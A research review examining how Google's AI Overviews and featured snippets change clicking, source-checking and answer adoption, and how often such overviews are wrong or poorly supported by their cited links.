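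The 1% is probably a slight undercount, because the team looked for clicks on only the first three cited sources and counted a click on a fourth in another category. They also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, and Google may have added or dropped some overviews in the meantime. Those changes would tend to make the two columns look more alike than they were. "Ended the browsing session" is a loose category, since it includes anyone who left the browser for five seconds or more, perhaps to answer a message.

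Google shows overviews more often for queries that are longer, start with a question word, or contain both a noun and a verb. Chapekis and colleagues therefore used a regression that controlled for these features and for each person's habits. People still clicked less and ended their sessions more often when an overview appeared.

Based on the published coefficients, the difference in clicks with and without an overview appears to depend on the query. For a three-word query that isn't a question, the odds of clicking a result are roughly half as high when an overview appears. For a ten-word question with a noun and a verb, they are only about a fifth lower. These estimates assume that the model used a plain word count, and they are imprecise because only one of the three terms behind the change is statistically significant at the usual threshold. Still, "half as many clicks" may overstate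 the difference for detailed questions.

The controls also can't account for every relevant difference between searches. "How many ounces are in a cup" and "how do I appeal a parking fine" are both questions with a noun and a verb, but few people need to open a page to answer the first. If Google shows overviews more often for questions with short answers, those searches would lead to fewer clicks even without the overviews. Chapekis and colleagues say their data can't support causal claims.

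### Hiding the overviews at random

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, dealt with this problem by choosing at random who would see overviews. In January 2026 they used Prolific to recruit Americans who used Google and Chrome on a desktop computer, and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 people, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. Another 396 people saw Google as usual. Participants searched for whatever they liked. In each group, over 95% either noticed no change to the page or weren't sure.

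The extension also recorded which searches would have produced an overview, about 42% of the total, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search with and without an overview.

| | Overviews left in place | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an overview** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| **Other searches** | | |
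| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no such click | 50% | 47% |

Overviews reduced clicks by 38%. Of every 100 searches with an overview, about 72 ended without a click to another website. Around 54 of those would have ended that way without the overview, and the overview accounts for the other 18.

People were randomly assigned to see overviews or not, so the two groups should have had similar habits and questions. The bottom half of the table also tests this, because it covers pages that the extension did not change. The small differences there could easily be due to chance. If the people without overviews had been more inclined to click in general, they would have clicked more on these pages too.

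The experiment also gives some idea of how far a comparison like Pew's is from the true effect of overviews. Among people who saw Google as usual, searches with an overview had 0.25 fewer clicks than searches without one. In the randomised comparison, the overview reduced clicks by 0.24. The share of searches without a click differed by 22 percentage points in the simple comparison and 18 in the randomised one. In this sample, comparing pages with and without overviews would have been only slightly misleading. That makes it more likely that much of Pew's difference is also causal, although the two studies covered different people in different years.

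The two studies also measured clicks differently, which helps explain why people seem to click so much more in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. Pew recorded only the next action after each page visit, while Agarwal and Sen counted every outside click from a search. Pew's panel also included people who rarely go online, whereas the experiment included only fairly active desktop users.

Nearly all of the effect on clicks came from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. Hiding these raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, and the first ordinary result gained the most. Hiding overviews lower down made almost no difference (0.68 against 0.69). However, Google chose the positions, so the searches with lower overviews may have been different kinds of searches.

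AI Overviews reduced clicks more among people over 37 and among those who said they were comfortable using AI tools. Trust in AI made no clear difference. The researchers tested five user characteristics, and the results for age and comfort only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so they need to be replicated.

### No more searches, and no less satisfaction

People who saw overviews did not make up for the lost clicks by searching more. They made about 98 searches each over the two weeks, and the difference from the other group was small enough to be chance.

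At the end of the study, people with and without overviews gave almost identical ratings for satisfaction with Google, quality of information and ease of finding it. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews take visitors from websites without measurably improving the search experience. That conclusion may understate the benefits of overviews, because participants were rating Google as a whole, most searches in both groups had no overview, and saving a few seconds on some searches might not change anyone's rating. The draft doesn't yet report how long people spent on the pages they opened.

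People who opened fewer pages were just as satisfied as people who opened more, so dissatisfaction is unlikely to prompt them to start opening pages again to check answers.

A third group of 295 people had all their searches redirected to AI Mode, Google's chat-like product. They clicked through to outside sites even less, 0.36 times per search compared with 0.52 for all searches on ordinary Google, and their ratings were about a point lower out of five. Many of them uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, so those who stayed may not be typical.

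The experiment showed that in many searches the overview replaced a web page the person would otherwise have opened. It did not measure whether anyone ended up with a correct answer, and fewer clicks don't always mean less checking. On a page of ordinary results, people often click because they haven't found an answer yet. With an overview they already have one, so opening a page becomes optional.

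### What people read when they don't click

In a 2020 eye-tracking study by Wu and colleagues, everyone who got an answer box read it. When the passage was useful, the box accounted for about half of the time people spent reading the results page, compared with 31% for the top result on a page without a box.

Searches were also shorter with a useful box, averaging 86 seconds per question compared with 104 seconds without a box. People spent less time on the pages they opened (55 seconds, down from 85) and more on the results page itself (about 32 seconds, up from 19). With a useless box, the average was 89 seconds, not significantly different from having no box, but people still opened fewer pages (1.8 on average, compared with 2.4).

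The comparison with pages that had no answer box is weak, because only six of the 30 participants saw those pages, and they saw no other kind. Much of the difference could come from those six being slow or thorough readers. The comparison between useful and useless boxes is better, because the same 12 people saw both. They read useful passages for 9.5 seconds and useless ones for 6.5, so they seem to have noticed when a passage didn't answer the question. False passages are harder to spot because they do answer the question, but incorrectly.

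People shown a useful answer box still looked at about five ordinary results, for just under two seconds each. That is long enough to notice a familiar website or an extract that flatly contradicts the box, but probably not to compare the evidence. People can therefore do some checking on the results page that would not show up in click records.

### Good abandonment

Search companies once treated a search without a click as a failure, assuming the person had found nothing worth opening. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, pointed out that the person may have found the answer on the results page. They called this good abandonment. For example, someone who searches for "1 USD in GBP" and sees the exchange rate has no reason to click.

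The three researchers, who worked at Google, sampled abandoned searches from one week of its logs in autumn 2008. A search counted as abandoned if the person clicked nothing and made no further search for 24 hours. The team read each query and judged whether an ideal results page could have answered it directly. In the United States, they judged that it could or might have for 32% of abandoned searches on computers and 55% on phones. Across the US, Japan and China, the figures ranged from 19% to 55%.

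These are upper limits, since they describe what a perfect results page could have done. When the team looked at Google's actual results, the page clearly or possibly answered the question in an average of 56% of these cases on computers and 70% on phones. The team still had to guess, because logs don't record what people wanted or whether they got it.

Without clicks, researchers have looked for other signs that people find an answer useful. In *Addressing Information Needs Directly in the Search Result Page* (2011), Chilton and Teevan found that answers on the results page took clicks away from ordinary results. They suggested looking at whether people came back and repeated the search, since someone who checks the same flight number every hour presumably finds the answer useful. Researchers can also ask people directly. In *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2016), Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues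 combined logs with a user study and found that people were more satisfied with simple answers, such as time zones, than with complex ones, such as news.

Wu and colleagues found something similar when they showed people five answers, with a useful one first. People clicked nothing in 18% of searches for a simple fact, but in only 7% of searches that needed a longer explanation. Medical questions like the one about traction are closer to the second kind, so skipping the click is more worrying for them than for a question about an exchange rate.

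Satisfaction is a weak test of good abandonment, because people can be satisfied with a false answer. Someone misled by a wrong AI Overview could close the page satisfied, and neither a log nor a satisfaction survey would reveal the mistake.

A missing click doesn't prove that someone accepted the answer uncritically. A physiotherapist who compares an overview about traction with years of training may leave without clicking, and so may a reader who simply believes the first sentence, so the two look the same in the data. People can also reject an answer without opening anything, as many did in the snippet experiment on health questions, where nobody could open a result.

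### Who checks, and what prompts them

To learn more about checking, researchers have to watch people who have a reason to check. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, whose chatbot was wrong half the time, most of the 199 participants were consistent in whether they checked. Of the 199, 82 visited at least one website that wasn't an AI tool for each of the six questions, 63 never did, and 54 did so for only some questions.

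The participants described themselves differently. When the researchers asked how they had decided what to trust, 115 gave answers suggesting they checked selectively, for example when something sounded wrong. The two counts don't cover quite the same behaviour, because people could also check with another AI tool. Still, many people seem to think they decide whether to check based on the particular answer, when checking is closer to a habit.

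People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other websites. People were more likely to look elsewhere when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether they checked, but the estimate is imprecise, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. If people don't check wrong answers more often than right ones, many of the answers they check are correct.

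The result on trust needs some caution because participants rated their trust after the task. Someone who had just caught the chatbot in several errors would probably have reported less trust. In that case, checking would have reduced trust, as well as trust reducing checking.

Only about 1% of the non-AI pages that people visited were linked in the chatbot's answers. People who wanted to check an answer mostly ran their own search, perhaps because each question page had a button for it. If searchers at home do the same, clicks on cited sources, including the 1% in Pew's data, understate how often people check.

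People probably check answers less often in general than they did in this study. Participants all saw a web search button beside every question and knew that an extension was recording the sites they visited. Many people dropped out when they learned about the extension, and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to put in effort.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning references. Even so, ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over references and clicking on them, at only about 22% and 12%. Average satisfaction ratings were above 4 out of 5 for most systems.

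Twelve students are too few to compare nine systems reliably, and they may already have known the answers to some of the questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn. The gap between hovering and clicking may arise because, on many systems, hovering takes almost no effort and brings up a small preview of the source, which may be all the checking that some people want to do.

How a system displays its sources can also affect how people use them. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) had 372 people write short essays on policy questions, such as universal health care, with the help of an AI research assistant. Hover previews made it easy to look at a source while writing. When answers contained many citations, people who had the sources in a sidebar aligned with the text wrote essays that an automated assessment scored higher for critical thinking. But everyone had to cite at least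 four sources, so the experiment can't show how often people would have looked at them unprompted.

### Trusting an answer because of the names beside it

Some people judge an AI answer by the sources it cites without opening them. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes interviews with 20 people who use AI to find news. They reported scanning the citations for outlets such as the New York Times or CNN, often without clicking. Nick Hagar, one of the researchers, said participants called this "a transitive property", meaning that if they trusted CNN, they could trust an AI answer that cited it.

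Looking at which site an answer cites is a sensible check, up to a point. An answer about traction that cites a hospital deserves more trust than one that cites a shop selling stretching tables. But the reader has to open the page to know whether an AI Overview's summary matches what the hospital wrote. A featured snippet is less likely to misstate its source, because it quotes the site directly.

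Interviewees in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of how people judge chatbot answers, also relied on the reputation of sources. Several had learned not to trust links automatically after some led to fake websites or to nothing. They wanted to see exactly which information supported each claim, which a list of well-known sources doesn't show.

A larger survey supports the same conclusion. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, reports an Ipsos poll of 1,000 people in the UK for a publishers' association, which has an obvious interest in showing that publishers' names matter. More than 90% trusted the AI answer when they completely trusted the cited source, compared with about 10% when they completely distrusted it.

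Almost half of those who trusted a source said they would click at least one link, but Pew recorded such clicks in only 1% of visits. The figures aren't directly comparable, because someone who clicks one link a month could truthfully say yes. People may also overestimate how often they click, as the chatbot users seem to have done with selective checking. Among people who completely trusted the source, 32% said they would take the answer and stop there. So did 35% of those who completely distrusted it, though perhaps because they had given up on the answer.

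The people in the news interviews knew that AI answers could be wrong and accepted this for convenience. Hagar said they used chatbots to get a basic understanding of a topic and still went to established outlets for in-depth research or important stories. That approach works only if they can tell in advance which questions are important enough to check.

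## Why do people adopt the answer at the top?

People seem to treat the top answer as information from a source that is usually right, and it persuades them more when it comes with reasons. Being at the top adds some influence. Researchers often explain adoption as anchoring, but the evidence fits that explanation poorly. No experiment has tested all the explanations against one another, so nobody knows how much each matters.

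### The wheel of fortune

The best-known anchoring experiment comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for people who got a 10 and 45% for people who got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

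People can also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending list and 512 for the ascending one. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed from there, so the descending list gave them a higher starting point. Both medians were far below the correct answer of 40,320.

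Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. In a rival theory, selective accessibility, considering whether the answer might be 65 brings to mind facts that fit a high number, but later experiments contradicted this. In a more recent account, stopping early is sensible because each further adjustment takes time and may improve the estimate only a little.

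The anchoring effect is well established. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, an analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found a large average effect (*g* = 0.825), which stayed large after a correction for journals' preference for positive results. With an effect of that size, a person given a high anchor would make a higher estimate than a person given a low one about 72% of the time. Numbers that people just happened to see had a weaker effect or none.

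### Is adopting an answer a form of anchoring?

The number on the wheel was unrelated to the United Nations, so participants were wrong to move their estimates towards it. A featured snippet, by contrast, answers the question and often gives a reason and a source. Someone who knows nothing about traction and moves towards the snippet's answer may simply be learning from it.

On a strict definition, a yes-or-no answer can't be an anchor. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues describe anchoring as numerical estimates moving towards numbers that people considered earlier. Search researchers use the word more loosely, to mean relying too much on whatever comes first. The idea of stopping too soon is also hard to apply to a question about traction, because there are no answers between yes and no to stop at. The idea could still apply to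 people's confidence, or to their attitudes on a scale.

The snippet study by Bink and colleagues is also evidence against the looser idea that a wrong snippet affects how people read the rest of the page. If it did, people should have found the correct results less believable, but the credibility ratings of those results hardly changed.

Participants had also answered the question before they saw the page, yet at least half of them switched when the snippet contradicted them. If people hold on to whatever comes first, these participants should have kept their own answers, much as the students held on to their first multiplications.

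Another difference from the wheel is that a source's record matters. Tversky and Kahneman's participants watched the wheel spin and still followed the number. In the advice experiments by Jones and colleagues, a false hint misled far fewer people after a run of hints they had learned were wrong than after a run of correct ones. If a stated answer worked like the number on the wheel, that record should have made little difference. The participants in the advice experiments were very sure of their answers, though, so a discredited hint might have more effect on someone who was unsure.

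Researchers could also test whether the people who anchor most on numbers adopt the most answers, but this would be hard at present. Röseler and colleagues examined more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that measures of a person's susceptibility to anchoring are unreliable. A weak link between anchoring and adoption might therefore reflect only poor measurement.

### Other explanations

| Explanation | Why people would adopt the answer | What it predicts |
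|---|---|---|
| Position | They read it first and may read little else | The same text loses most of its influence lower on the page |
| Saving effort | Checking takes time and thought | People adopt more when rushed and less when accuracy pays |
| Fluent wording | Text that is easy to read feels true | Clearer wording makes the same claim more convincing |
| Trust | They have faith in the search engine or in AI | People with more trust adopt more, and a familiar name helps |
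| Reasonable deference | The source is usually right | People adopt more when unsure and less once they learn the source is poor |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Trust and deference overlap in particular, since deferring to a source is reasonable only if it deserves trust.

### Position

An answer's position at the top is a secondary reason people adopt it. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, a summary in the middle of the list of results still had more than half the effect on attitudes that it had at the top.

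The study's explanation for the rest is anchoring, but a simpler explanation is that some participants stopped reading before they reached the middle of the list. A box halfway down also stands out from the links around it. To separate the effect of position from that of appearance, researchers would have to show the same text as an ordinary result, which the study did not do.

AI agents that search on people's behalf are also sensitive to the order of results. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models on questions about fictional people and events, so the models could not already know the answers. The first results page always had one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. When the misleading document came first instead of the correct one, nine of the models adopted the wrong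 answer more often, by between 7.6 and 66 percentage points. Too many of the tenth model's responses were missing to tell which way it moved. When the researchers put all the evidence in the prompt in full, they detected no such effect in nine of the ten, which suggests that order matters partly because it affects which documents a model opens. When the misleading document came first, Claude Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer in none of the 58 trials where it opened the correct document, compared with 43% of the trials where it didn't. MiniMax M2.5 still adopted the wrong answer 66% of the time after opening the correct document. Labels can sway models too. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026), making one paper look more prestigious changed 21.7% of recommendations, and about two thirds of those changes favoured the paper that looked more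 prestigious.

### Saving effort and "cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from cases where people hand one step of a problem to a tool, such as a calculator, but still do the reasoning themselves.

In three experiments, participants solved seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Most participants could ask a chatbot for help, and they did on just over half of the puzzles. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to randomly give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

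| Experiment and condition | Correct without AI | Correct with AI available | Followed a wrong answer after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | about 51% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 38.9% | 72.3% |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% | 57.7% |

The last column overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones that tempt people anyway, and many participants would have given them without help. The drop in accuracy is a better measure. In the first experiment, people got 45.8% of the puzzles right without the chatbot and 31.5% when it was available but wrong, a drop of 14 points. Only about 53% asked it on those puzzles. If its wrong answers affected only the people who asked, their accuracy fell by about 27 points.

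When the chatbot was right, accuracy rose to 71.0%. Averaging this with the 31.5% gives the 51% in the table, about 5 points better than people did alone. A chatbot that was wrong half the time still helped slightly because the participants were wrong more than half the time on their own. The advantage disappeared only in the group with rewards and feedback, where people did much better unaided. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their figures support this.

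The evidence that people follow answers to save effort is mixed. A 30-second limit did not make people follow wrong answers more often, but it reduced how often they followed right answers from 80.3% to 67.4%, perhaps because some ran out of time. If some people also ran out of time before they could follow wrong answers, that could have hidden an increase.

Rewards seem to help people reject wrong answers. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for everyone else. But the money may not have been the cause, because the feedback also showed them that the chatbot made mistakes, and payment made no difference in the wheel experiment. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't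 know"*, people paid for accuracy asked for advice less often.

People's willingness to think hard may affect whether they ask for help more than whether they believe the answer. In the first experiment, participants who said they enjoyed demanding thinking used the chatbot less, but when they did use it, they were not reliably less likely to follow it. Google users see the answer whether or not they want it.

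The snippet study gives little support to the idea that people adopt the top answer to save effort. Participants had to rate all ten results, and they spent an average of 93 to 98 seconds on each type of page, with or without a snippet, so skipping the rest of the page can't explain why they adopted the answer. Effort probably matters more at home, where AI Overviews lead people to open fewer links.

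Taking longer did not clearly protect people either. Among participants who saw a wrong snippet, those who spent longer tended to judge the results' credibility slightly less accurately, but faster and slower participants across the whole study did not differ significantly. Bink and colleagues did not test whether slower participants gave better final answers. In their later study on debated questions, slower readers adopted the snippet's type of argument at least as often as faster ones. Participants in both studies chose how long to spend, and some may have been slow because they were confused.

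### Fluent wording and conversation

Model-written text is usually clear and confident, and people tend to find text more credible when it is easy to read. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of presentation on 1,222 people. Some read an encyclopedia page, some watched a video of a chatbot typing the same text, and others heard it from a voice assistant. The text was accurate for half of the topics and contained errors or contradictions for the other half. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each text was.

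In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate texts from flawed ones when they heard them than when they read the encyclopedia page. People also did worse with the chatbot than with the encyclopedia page in the second experiment (*p* = 0.029), but in the first the difference could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.212). The abstract reports the result for both kinds of conversational agent without mentioning this exception.

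Ease of reading doesn't explain the chatbot's effect, because people rated the chatbot's text and the encyclopedia page almost equally easy to understand (5.77 and 5.90 on a 7-point scale in the second experiment). They felt more as if they were dealing with an intelligent being when they watched the chatbot (3.53 against 2.56). Anderl and colleagues suggest that people expect a chatbot to be trying to tell the truth because they expect this of other people in conversation. But participants gave these ratings after judging the texts, so the study can't show that the feeling made the errors harder to spot.

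A language model writes AI Overviews, but on the page they look more like the encyclopedia entry than the chat. The extra credibility of conversation is therefore more likely to apply to Google's AI Mode. The study also used the same wording throughout, so it did not test whether fluent writing is more persuasive than clumsy writing. To test that, researchers would have to put clear and awkward versions of the same false claim in the answer box.

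### Trust

People who trust AI more seem to follow it more. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. But participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so causation may run both ways, as in the study by Yazan and colleagues.

In the conversation study's second experiment, some participants saw the names ChatGPT, Alexa or Wikipedia and others saw unnamed versions, but both groups gave practically the same credibility ratings. Google's name might still matter to people who have used Google for twenty years. An experimenter could test this by showing the same results page under Google's name and under the name of an unknown search engine.

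People may also adopt an answer because they trust the site behind the snippet. Bink and colleagues report that people rated results from credible sources, such as the National Health Service, higher than results from sites such as eBay, whether or not the information was correct. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team had sorted the sources into credible and non-credible groups by participants' own average ratings, which guaranteed a difference between the groups.

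People don't seem to need strong trust in snippets to adopt their answers. Before the study, participants rated their tendency to trust the information in snippets at an average of 4.57 out of 7, just above the midpoint, but many of them still adopted the answers.

### When following the answer is reasonable

Suppose answer boxes are right 85% of the time, and Anna thinks there is a 70% chance that traction doesn't help back pain. The box says that it does. There are two ways this could have happened:

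- Traction helps and the box is right: 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255
- Traction doesn't help and the box is wrong: 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.105

The chance that traction helps is now 0.255 divided by 0.360, or about 71%, so Anna should switch. If she had started out 90% sure that it doesn't help, the chance would be 39%, and she should keep her answer but be less sure of it. On a yes-or-no question, a person should switch whenever the box is more likely to be right than they are.

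This assumes that the rest of the page adds nothing and that the box is equally likely to be wrong in either direction. If search engines tend to favour pages that say treatments work, a "yes" from the box should count for less than a "no". Most people have never seen figures on how often answer boxes are wrong, so they can only go by their own experience.

People in the snippet study behaved roughly as the calculation suggests they should. When the snippet contradicted them, 66.7% of unsure people changed their answer, compared with 42.9% of confident ones. But unsure people are easier to sway by almost any means, so this result also fits the other explanations.

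People followed a source less once they learned from feedback that it made mistakes, which is better evidence for deference. Even with feedback and rewards, though, Shaw and Nave's participants followed more than half of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot.

It may be reasonable to follow a source that is sometimes wrong, but people who do so should be less certain than the participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment were. Access to the chatbot raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, while their accuracy rose by only about 5 points.

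### Is "uncritical" the right word?

Shaw and Nave describe cognitive surrender as uncritical adoption, and *Can You Tell Me?* describes people who saw a wrong overview in similar terms. Both studies mainly recorded people's answers and inferred from them how much thought people had given the questions.

Some evidence suggests that people weigh what they read. In the 2023 study by Bink and colleagues, participants wrote considered reasons for their views and still shifted towards the snippet's position. They may have made up some of those reasons afterwards to justify the change. But in the advice experiments by Jones and colleagues, a model's arguments for a false answer persuaded more people than a hint that only stated one, so the arguments seem to have mattered.

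Shaw and Nave's participants rejected 20.2% of the chatbot's wrong answers but only 7.3% of its right ones. This suggests that some of them examined the answers, since otherwise the two rates should have been about the same, except when people had already solved the puzzle. People who did better on a short intelligence test were also much less likely to follow a wrong answer after asking for it, perhaps because they could see the flaw. Others may have looked for a flaw and not found one.

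People can spot a bad answer to a puzzle by thinking harder, but to find out whether traction helps back pain, they need evidence from outside the answer box. Someone who reads a snippet carefully and finds its argument convincing, but never asks what the search engine left out, can adopt the same wrong answer as an uncritical reader.

A better test would vary the quality of the argument in the box while keeping its answer and position the same. Some people would see a sound-looking summary of trials, and others would see a bad reason, such as a shop's claim that traction must work because it sells well. If both versions persuaded equally many people, it would be fair to use the word "uncritical".

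## How often are prominent answers wrong, and do they help or harm on balance?

In the best-known test of AI Overviews, from February 2026, about 9% of the overviews answered a factual question wrongly. The 2022 snippet experiment suggests that featured snippets with that error rate would make people more accurate on average, although people who got a wrong snippet would do much worse. Both findings depend heavily on the questions. In a set of difficult health questions, doctors' checklists could test some of the overviews for a particular dangerous or false claim, and 22% of those overviews contained one.

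### How often AI Overviews appear

Estimates of how often Google shows an overview range from 8% to 96% of searches, mostly because researchers search for different things. Xu and colleagues used trending queries, about half of them on sport, and got an overview for 13.7%. The figure was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions, 84% for those that began with "how" and 48% for those that began with "who".

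Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, also got few overviews for trending queries (8.1%). But they got overviews for 51.5% of 5,000 ordinary queries that people had typed into Bing, and the team considers this its most representative figure. Health questions almost always produce an overview. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and got overviews for 96.4%.

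| Source | Searches | Date | Share with an overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Everyday searches by 900 US adults | March 2025 | 18% |
| Hu and colleagues | Questions about pregnancy and baby care | April 2025 | 84% |
| Grossman and colleagues | Ordinary Bing queries | December 2025 | 51.5% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Everyday searches by US desktop users | January 2026 | 42% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending queries | March and April 2026 | 13.7% |
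| Agnoli and colleagues | Long health questions | September 2026 | 96.4% |

The two rows on everyday searches are the best guide to what people see at home. They suggest that overviews became more common during 2025, but some of the rise may come from differences between the groups, since the second group searched more and had habits more typical of younger people.

The choice of queries affects how often AI Overviews appear, even within one subject. They appeared for 7.5% of the trending political queries that Xu's team tried and for 93.8% of the political queries in Grossman's study.

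### Wrong answers to factual questions

The 9% figure comes from Oumi, an AI company that tested overviews for the New York Times. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions that OpenAI wrote to test language models, such as when Bob Marley's home became a museum. A language model compared each overview with the known answer. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Star's reprint of the Times report, puts accuracy at 85% in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the hardest questions, and 91% in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3.

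The second figure covers only the 1,609 overviews that Oumi could assess in that round, or 37% of the questions, according to the company's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026). Oumi dropped a question if no overview appeared after several tries, or if it could not find the exact passage behind every link. Overviews with sources that are hard to trace may have a higher or lower error rate than the rest.

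"Correct" here also refers only to the answer to the question, so an overview that gives the right year for the museum counts as correct even if it adds a false detail about the building.

Google said the study had "serious holes" and made three objections. The first is that SimpleQA contains wrong answers. Webb replies that each Gemini model's scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version differ by at most about three percentage points. Three points would still be a third of a 9% error rate.

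Google also objected that Oumi had used one AI to grade another. People at Oumi checked small samples of the graders' decisions by hand. Webb gives the size of only one sample, which had 25 overviews. That is enough to detect a grader that is often wrong, but not one that is wrong a few percent of the time.

The third objection, that the questions don't reflect what people search for, is the most serious. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that the questions are harder than average, because OpenAI kept only those that had caused at least one of its older models to make something up. But OpenAI also required each question to have a single undisputed answer that would not change over time, which many questions about health or politics lack. The error rate for everyday searches could therefore be lower or higher than 9%.

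In Ortiz (2026), *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, the computer scientist Maarten Sap calls this objection "somewhat valid" but says that outside tests are crucial. David Bader, also a computer scientist, says in the same article that Google has not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy figures. Google has reported that Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time in one of its own tests, but it says that overviews do better because they draw on search results.

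The New York Times estimated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. This assumes that every search produces an overview. If between 18% and 52% do, the figure falls to between 9 and 27 million. Both calculations assume that overviews are wrong as often on everyday searches as on SimpleQA questions.

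Google may write a new AI Overview for each search, so two people who type the same question seconds apart can get different answers, and nobody could compile a fixed list of the wrong ones. Grossman and colleagues found that the sources for overviews changed more between two runs of the same query than ordinary search results did.

### Claims that the links don't support

Several widely quoted figures about AI Overviews measure whether the linked pages support the text, not whether the text is true. Three teams have measured this support and got very different results.

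| | Webb | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Short and factual | Trending queries | Long health questions |
| Text used to check each claim | The passages behind the links | Full text of every page the overview cites | The pages cited for that statement |
| Unsupported claims | 33% | 11.0% | about 43% |

Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. If a page supports a claim in its last paragraph but the link points to its first, Oumi's check would count the claim as unsupported and Xu's would not. Xu's team also accepted support from any page cited anywhere in the overview. Agnoli's team also points out that its questions were more complex than Xu's and that it used a different AI grader. That grader was stricter than human graders, so the team adjusted the result from 53% to 43% (95% confidence interval, 31% to 55%).

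The topic alone can't explain the gap. Health had the highest rate of support of any topic in Xu's study, at 94.8%, though that figure is based on only 74 overviews.

An unsupported claim may still be true. Of the 98,020 claims that Xu and colleagues checked, 7.0% were unsupported because no cited page mentioned them. In one case, an overview said that a website sold Coachella festival tickets, but the cited pages named other sellers. The website might well have sold tickets too. For another 1.4% of claims, the cited pages disagreed.

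Some of these claims may have had support on pages from Facebook, YouTube and other social platforms, which overviews often cite but the researchers did not read. If those pages backed every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Fewer than half of the claims in the climate category had support, mainly because weather forecasts had changed by the time the team collected the pages.

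The remaining 2.7% of claims contradicted a cited page, and these are the most likely to be false. One overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft only loops around it. Even these claims may be true, though, because the cited page could be wrong.

A claim can also be false even when the linked source supports it. Google's AI Overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987. The correct year is 1986, but the Wikipedia page Google linked to gave both years.

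Evidence is mixed on whether overviews are more accurate when their sources support their claims. In Oumi's data, roughly half of the claims in wrong overviews were unsupported, compared with about a third in correct ones. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between support and accuracy in their full set of health questions and only a very weak one among the shorter questions. Overviews without links scored about as well on doctors' criteria as those with links. The researchers suggest that Gemini may write mostly from what it learned in training, or write the answer first and then look for matching pages. In either case, the links would be a poor guide to where the answer came from.

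The New York Times also reported that support got worse as accuracy improved, with the share of correct answers lacking full support rising from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3. Webb's breakdown shows that these figures count correct answers without full support as a share of all overviews, correct or not, on the 158 questions Oumi could assess in both rounds. Among correct overviews alone, the shares are about 42% and 60%. The rise is too large to be chance. The measure is strict, since one unsupported claim is enough for an overview to fail, and the overviews in the February test had about three claims each.

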